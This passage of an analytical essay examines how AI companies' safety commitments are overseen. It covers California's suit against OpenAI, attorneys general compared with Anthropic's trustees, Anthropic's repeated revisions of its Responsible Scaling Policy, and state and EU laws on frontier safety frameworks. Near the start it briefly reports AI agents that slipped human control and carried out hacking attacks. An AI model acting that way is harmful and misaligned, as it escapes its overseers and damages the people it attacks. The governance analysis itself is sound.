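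The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a whole community). Bonta could have brought both even if OpenAI had never been a charity. They may be easier to prove than a breach of the memorandum. To prove a breach by showing that directors considered something other than the mission, the state would need to know what they were thinking. For an unfair competition claim, it can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

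California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might instead count every customer who received a misleading assurance, which would make the total far larger. Any money taken from the Foundation would reduce the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, so an order to change the company's practices would serve his purposes better. No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was filed.

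### Elected officials compared with private trustees

At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors do roughly what Anthropic's trustees do, and the attorneys general watch those directors. Nobody watches Anthropic's trustees on the public's behalf.

California and Delaware elect their attorneys general for four-year terms. Voters can remove one who neglects to supervise OpenAI, though few people choose an attorney general based on how he oversees charities. A new attorney general inherits the memorandum but may care less about it than his predecessor did. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which makes a sudden change of policy less likely but means the public can't replace the trustees.

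An attorney general has investigators, lawyers and the power to demand documents, while Anthropic's trustees can only request information. But the office also handles many other matters, from consumer fraud to environmental law, and it would have to convince a judge to appoint a director or halt a release, which may take years.

Bonta also has no shares, but his state has a large financial interest in the industry. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum's first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and its introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that this interest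 does not control his decisions. It might have more influence on an attorney general who faced a weaker economy and a credible threat that OpenAI would leave.

States seem willing to sue OpenAI. At least eight other states were already suing it over harm from its chatbot, the Associated Press reported. Florida also asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. That request goes further than anything in the memorandum, though Florida has no special role in supervising the Foundation.

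These cases followed events that the public had heard about. Elected officials get attention for suing over a famous cyberattack, but not for asking whether a committee has enough staff. Attorneys general are therefore likely to be better at punishing visible failures than at noticing a safeguard that slowly stops working. Private trustees who have good information and are willing to look could notice the problem earlier.

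Stockholders cannot vote to override an attorney general. The federal government might limit the office's powers, and it has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. But a ban on state AI laws might not affect state charity law, because that law applies to hospitals and museums as much as to OpenAI.

### Changes before a stock market listing

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a listing, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that the listing could take place in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI may ask to change some of its commitments before then. Investors might want to elect their own director, or ask for a narrow definition of the safety questions on which directors must ignore investors' interests. Anthropic added its founders' share to its plans only a few months before it listed, so a company's structure can change late in the process.

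OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create new stock whose holders can vote on directors. If the new stock took away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, California would also be entitled to 21 days' notice. OpenAI might be able to adopt a narrower reading of "safety and security" without approval or notice, since the certificate does not define the term. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in place after a stock market listing.

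The attorneys general would have the most influence before OpenAI's shares start trading. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about disputes over who controls it, and an unresolved dispute could lower the price or delay the sale. Bonta and Jennings, or their successors, could use that pressure to seek a definition of the safety questions, dedicated staff for the committee and notice of serious incidents. After the listing, an order restricting OpenAI could also cost thousands of public stockholders money, which might make an elected official more reluctant to seek one.

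## What happens to safety policies that a company can rewrite itself?

Leading AI companies put their most detailed safety commitments in frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. Each company can rewrite its own policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times, and in the largest revision it dropped a commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

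### How Anthropic amends its policy

Anthropic's procedure for amending its Responsible Scaling Policy has hardly changed since 2023, when the company announced that its board must approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have proposed the amendments. In the first two major versions, Anthropic promised to publish amendments before they took effect. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it may publish them on the day they take effect, with a log of what is different.

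The trustees can advise the board against a change but can't block it, and nobody has to publish their advice. The board has had more reason to follow that advice since April 2026, when directors they chose became a majority, because the trustees can replace directors who ignore them. But the duty to consult the trustees is a clause in the same policy, so a board could delete it after consulting them about the deletion.

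In 2023 Anthropic called the policy "a formal directive of its board". Such a directive binds executives more than a public statement would, because they must follow it until the board changes it, but it does not limit the board.

### Eight revisions in less than three years

The table sorts the main changes by their effect on Anthropic's commitments, based on the change logs and the text of the policy. Some of the sorting is debatable, since a narrower rule may also be a better one.

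| Version | Weaker or narrower | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the danger level; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; widened an exception for reckless rivals | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; added internal critique and outside advice |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
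| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the undertaking to pause; made the strictest security standard a recommendation to the industry | Added regular Risk Reports, a public list of safety goals, and a Trust veto in some cases |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Dropped the requirement for separate internal reviewers of Risk Reports | Stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
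| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Raised the level of help with new biological or chemical weapons that counts as dangerous | Lowered the amount of harm such weapons must be able to cause |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Let Anthropic limit the full Risk Reports to 200 employees; narrowed the threshold for AI research | Required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report |

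Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has relaxed a rule because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient. After a year under the first version, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that one set of tests was not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It then relaxed both rules, explaining that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic had just missed the rules it was relaxing. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week because the new rules were harder to verify, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from mid-2026.

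Timing can also raise doubts about a minor change. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard, ASL-3, and applied it to its models for the first time. It argued that few employees could steal a model anyway, and that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided whether to accept it, just before it had to comply with the standard.

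The least visible changes are to definitions. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. Under version 3.4, a model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the overall pace of AI progress. If AI tools tripled researchers' output while a chip shortage cut progress by two thirds, the overall pace would not change, so the second test would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which it conceded has proved difficult to define. Its remaining duties to delay a model, and its automatic duty to obtain an outside review, mostly apply only once a model has crossed this threshold, so a small edit to the definition can postpone several commitments at once.

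### What version 3.0 removed

In its original policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) more directly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could still take interim measures instead of stopping altogether.

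Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this undertaking and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that AI that can automate research have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced states from stealing a model. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and publish what it finds.

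An appendix keeps some duties to delay a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, but these duties depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
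| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until it matches their safeguards |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Explain its decision in a Risk Report, with no duty to delay |

Anthropic expects the last case, which is also when a company is most tempted to go ahead. In this case, the board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the danger from competitors, so each has a real veto, which the earlier versions of the policy lacked.

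Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic cannot tell how careful a secretive rival is, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the strict ones.

### Anthropic's reasons and the board's part

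Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this weak persuaded few people. It also cited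 a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" for a company alone.

Anthropic could have kept the undertaking by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it rejected this because doing so would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund also mention that the old rules gave a company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

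Little is known about the roles of the board and the Trust. The rules required the board to approve version 3.0 and consult the trustees, and there is no public evidence that it failed to do either. But the announcement does not mention the trustees, and their advice is not public. The change took effect seven weeks before the Trust's directors became a majority of the board, so the trustees had less influence over the decision than they would have had after that.

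Soon afterwards, version 3.2 gave the Trust the rights over outside reviews that an anonymous post had described in June, and a right to regular briefings. The trustees may have asked for these powers in return for accepting version 3.0, or the company may have offered them unprompted. Either way, a later board can remove the powers because they are in the policy.

### Had Anthropic presented the policy as binding?

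Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it the same month in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

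Critics think this concession is too small. One wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had never told him the policy depended on what other companies did. They had said the company might revise it as it learned more, which he considered a very different condition. Another critic, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Both critics are recalling private conversations, but their accounts agree with Karnofsky's own account of the impression people had.

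The texts support the critics more for 2023 than for later years. The exception in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in version 2.0 was much broader and applied if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Anyone who joined or trusted Anthropic in 2023 therefore had good reason to think the commitment was nearly unconditional, though someone who read the footnotes in 2025 no longer did.

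From the first version, Anthropic (2023) was open about its general right to amend its framework, which it described as "one that will evolve over time". But readers could reasonably expect new evidence about models to drive the changes. Anthropic based version 3.0 partly on such evidence and partly on competition and politics, which it could largely have foreseen in 2023.

Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the undertaking and when it dropped it, and his co-founders still worked at the company. Thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had joined later. The problem that Kydland and Prescott described can therefore arise without a change of leaders.

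### Would a pause by one company reduce risk?

Anthropic's argument depends on how easily rivals could replace its models. Suppose a pause removes one unit of risk, but customers move a share *s* of their work to rivals' models that are *k* times as dangerous for the same work. The pause then reduces total risk only if *s* × *k* is less than 1.

In an example with invented numbers, 80% of the work moves to models that are 1.5 times as dangerous, so *s* × *k* is 1.2 and the pause makes the world slightly more dangerous. If only half of the work moves, *s* × *k* is 0.75 and the pause removes a quarter of a unit of risk. A company with a long lead is hard to replace, so *s* is small. The appendix to version 3.0 is consistent with this, since it keeps the duty to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead.

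The calculation leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else. Anthropic stresses that by pausing it would lose influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Williams and Freund stress that a pause would send a signal that is hard to ignore, because the company would be giving up revenue over the danger of its own model. They doubt that a company would get the same reaction if it called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified a release anyway. Nobody has measured either effect, because no leading company has paused for long enough while its rivals continued.

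Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to favour it. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. Their argument is a good reason to stop relying on the old undertaking, but it is a weaker defence of the company, because a commitment is meant to change what leaders would otherwise do. If leaders may drop every promise they expect to break, the remaining promises will be those that are easy to keep.

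They also suggest promises that Anthropic could keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither promise would put Anthropic far behind its rivals. Anthropic adopted neither in version 3.0, so competition cannot explain everything it left out.

### What a proper procedure protects

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic followed its own rules when it dropped the commitment. It gave detailed reasons and published the new text. It also acted before the commitment would have forced it to stop, which is better than rushing to change the rule once a dangerous model is ready.

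These steps made the change visible but not difficult. The executives who would have had to carry out a pause proposed removing that requirement, and they needed approval only from a board that included two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Nobody outside the company had to consent, and employees and the public had no set period to object before the new policy took effect. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions would not have helped. It checks only whether the company followed the policy's procedures, so a company can pass every year even as it weakens its commitments.

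A company that changes its own policy still risks its reputation, but for Anthropic the damage seems to have been bearable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in the month version 3.0 of its policy came out and at $965 billion three months later. Revenue was growing very quickly, so this doesn't show that investors approved of the change, but it does suggest that they didn't punish it enough to deter the next one. The essay also reports that a prediction market's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy had fallen from about a third to 2%, dropping at each revision. Outsiders seem to have stopped relying on the commitment, which removes much of its value even if the company would have kept it.

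Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. A company is always free to pause, so this gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves the main decisions to management. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. Changes to the framework go through the same group and leaders.

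When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

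This is stricter than Anthropic's current position, because OpenAI keeps its higher requirements until a rival has acted. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also meet the requirement to stay ahead of it with weak ones. And once a dangerous system is available to everyone, it becomes easier to argue that a second one adds little risk.

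The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's framework allows it. Anthropic has no such check outside its own policy. Its Trust can veto arguments based on rivals' behaviour, but that veto comes from the policy it is supposed to check. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

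Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, is looser than either. In the February 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and internal councils review its response when a model reaches a warning level. The company has no counterpart to Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation, so its leaders can change the framework without consulting anyone outside Alphabet.

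All three companies have therefore made their strictest safeguards depend partly on their rivals. If each waits for evidence that the others are careful, all of them may keep weaker safeguards even though each would prefer that everyone adopt stricter ones. A unilateral commitment could break this deadlock, but competition makes that kind of commitment the hardest to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

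In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to succeeding first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

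The Charter is a public statement of principles, separate from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. It contains no amendment procedure. It was still on OpenAI's website when the company reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI is not known to have ever acted on the promise, and it is unclear whether its current leaders would consider themselves bound by it.

The agreement with California's attorney general doesn't clearly protect OpenAI's promise to help a rival. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, but it could argue that helping a rival is only one way to pursue that mission and that it can choose another. If that argument held, management could delete the promise without a vote. A rival that expected OpenAI's help would have no contract to enforce.

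OpenAI's management may never need to delete its promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and start helping it. OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success, so it could avoid acting on the promise by disputing any of the three. The promise would also take effect at the worst time for OpenAI's investors, when a competitor was about to win. A director who wanted to keep it could cite the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, but the other directors would first have to agree that this was a safety decision. Competition law might also limit how closely two leading companies could work together.

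### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for governments to cooperate, but Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. Thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would host the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would take the other steps only if the rest of the industry did too.

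Using evaluators avoids the problem that ended the commitment to pause. A company spends some money and gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to stop while others continue, so its leaders have less reason to abandon the evaluators. They would have more reason if the evaluators found something that could delay an important model.

The chief executive or his successor can withdraw a promise made in an essay without a vote. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, published two months earlier, does not mention embedded evaluators. If Anthropic added them to the policy, its executives would need the board's approval to remove them, and would have to consult the trustees and publish the change. Including the plan in a prospectus gives investors grounds to complain if it was misleading, but does not oblige the company to continue the programme forever.

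OpenAI's pledge is even easier to escape, because a promise to match Anthropic requires nothing if Anthropic stops. The Foundation's safety committee could make the pledge more durable by requiring the company to keep the evaluators as a safety measure. Management would then need the committee's agreement to dismiss them.

Leaders of either company could also keep the evaluators but restrict what they see, for example by excluding a sensitive training run, or they could choose evaluators who depend on the company for work. Anthropic has rules against some of this for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish concerns about its conduct if they protect confidential information. If the embedded evaluators' contracts gave them the same rights, and a right to announce that they had lost access,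 the company could still end the arrangement but would find it hard to do so quietly.

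## What does the law require when a company changes its safety policy?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. These laws let each company set its policy's standards and lower them later, as long as it publishes and explains the change. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce the risks their AI poses. These duties fall on the company, so new leaders inherit them even if they disagree with the people who wrote the policy.

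### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

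A covered company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before a release. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that phrase, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether a change needs explaining.

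New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, its final text, repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. But it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives the state a slightly better argument against a vague framework. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. Companies must file a statement with this office naming their large owners, and renew it if ownership of a model changes. The state will learn about some new owners this way, but it has no say in what they do with the policy.

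Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to keep a framework and the 30-day rule also start in 2028. That version bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

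An auditor can therefore catch a company that ignores its policy, but has no mandate to decide whether the policy is strict enough. A draft of California's SB 53 that the State Assembly analysed would have required similar audits every year from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

### The European rules and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by requesting information, examining models or recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*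 (2025).

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other suitable means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. A company that signs must keep a framework that includes "systemic risk acceptance criteria", as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports. These are the conditions under which the company considers a model's risk acceptable. When the company updates the framework, it must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

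| Rules | In force | What a change to the policy triggers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publication and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | The same, and the next annual audit checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
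| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | For signatories, a record of the reasons and a copy to the AI Office within five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No legal duty | None |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the penalty amounts for Illinois.

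On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord in the last row. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A later chief executive could therefore abandon it simply by announcing the decision.

### What happens when new leaders delete a threshold

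Suppose all four laws cover a company that has promised not to release any model able to give expert help with biological weapons until its safeguards pass a certain test. New leaders take over and delete the promise on 1 March 2028. On 10 March, they release a model whose safeguards would have failed the test.

In California, the company has until 31 March, three weeks after the release, to publish the new framework and its justification. But it must publish a separate transparency report by the release on 10 March. That report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results, and what the company did to meet the framework's requirements, so an attentive reader could notice that day that the test had played no part.

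The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to block either the deletion or the release, but he can seek a penalty if the company publishes late or makes a misleading statement. Leaving the old framework on the website until 31 March would be risky, because anybody who read it after the release would think the threshold still applied. If the company had instead released the model on 28 February and deleted the threshold the next day, it would have broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million.

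The company would have to do the same things in New York, and the new office there might by then also require a copy of the framework. In Illinois, an auditor would examine the change at the next annual audit, perhaps months later. If the company had published and justified the new framework on time, the auditor could report full compliance.

The European rules could cause the new leaders more trouble. If the company has signed the Code, it must give the AI Office the new framework by 8 March, two days before the release. The leaders also cannot remove the threshold without replacing it, since the Code requires them to state some criteria for accepting risk. If the Commission thinks the remaining safeguards are inadequate, it can demand evidence and ultimately restrict or recall the model in Europe. Two days is hardly enough time for that, so any action would probably come after the release.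 The company could also avoid the Commission's powers by keeping the model out of the European market.

Under all of these rules, only people inside the company's own structure could be sure of stopping the release in time. At Anthropic these are the directors, who must approve changes to the policy, and at OpenAI they are the members of the Foundation's safety committee.

### What the duties add

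These laws make it riskier for a company to break its safety policy but little harder to change it. A leader who wants to release a model that fails a test can amend the test first, explain why, and face no penalty. This is close to the case where leaders amend freely in the worked example about temptation and new facts.

The legal duty to publish changes still has some value because a company cannot remove it. A later board at Anthropic could delete the policy's promise to publish changes, but SB 53 would still require the company to publish any material change to a framework the law covers. An attorney general can also act when a company breaches its framework, without having to prove that anyone was misled.

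California also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to the attorney general, even if the company has broken no rule. A covered company must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses. In the example, a member of the safety team could warn the directors that the deleted test had mattered. Such a warning may be more useful than the published justification to directors chosen by an outside trust, who otherwise depend on what management tells them.

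The requirement to justify a change is the weakest part of these laws. None of the three state laws sets a standard for the justification, so a company could write that competition had made the old threshold impractical. The justification also comes too late to influence the decision. The OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, which leaves time for an objection. If legislators required the same notice for any change that weakens a framework, employees, trustees and officials could respond before the change took effect.

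SB 53 leaves other laws in place. An attorney general who thought the release was dangerous could still bring an unfair competition or public nuisance claim, as California did against OpenAI, and ask a judge to order changes.

### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Precise commitments carry the most legal risk, because a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a failure to take "appropriate" care. The state laws add to this problem because they excuse misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but have no such exception for breaches of the framework. Anthropic risked only embarrassment when it admitted in 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late. Under SB 53, the same admission could be evidence of a violation, though presumably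 a minor one, since the penalty depends on severity.

There is little direct evidence so far, because the oldest state law has been in force for less than a year. Companies may be separating their legal duties from their ambitions. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, the company can weaken the voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day rule. It still must not mislead the public about either document, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

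Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the argument that the threat of a fine leads companies to weaken their policies, but Anthropic gave other reasons, chiefly competition and unclear test results. In early 2025, months before California passed the law, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their own safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour, so companies evidently weaken their policies without that threat too.

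The fines are also too small to give a company much reason to delete a promise or to keep one. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York also reduced its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest covered company, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If that company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of breaking a promise, its expected penalty would be at most $100,000. Companies have more reason to delete promises in Europe, where one with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. But European law also makes it harder to avoid a fine by promising nothing, because a company must mitigate risk whatever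 its framework contains.

American states could copy that approach by setting a minimum. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the new office to write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. Companies might still weaken promises that go beyond the minimum, so its level would matter a great deal. The annual review would help keep the standards current, and it would let officials who do not profit from a release revise them. Another Gounardes bill in the New York State Senate would have outsiders verify that companies follow their own frameworks, but it would not strengthen weak promises.

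### Repeal and federal pre-emption

A legislature can change these laws more easily than investors can amend some companies' charters. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the original law in court.

Congress could also pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the administration's main attempts over the previous year as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. The executive order, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department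 to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

Political pressure can work even without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

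Congress has been less willing to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That concern applies less to these three laws, which share most of their wording and place their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

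The most important proposal for safety policies is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text. The revision raises the question of who decides which law is more protective when, for example, one requires audits and another requires faster incident reports.

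Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but it was unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, American companies could again change their safety policies without telling anyone, unless their own rules, their contracts or European law required them to disclose the changes.

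## What protects trustees and directors from undue influence?

Laws on safety policies mostly apply after a release, so only trustees and directors are likely to stop a dangerous release in time. Someone who wants it approved may find it easier to help choose agreeable trustees and directors, or to make a difficult one worry about losing her seat, than to amend the documents that give them their power.

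### Where the pressure comes from

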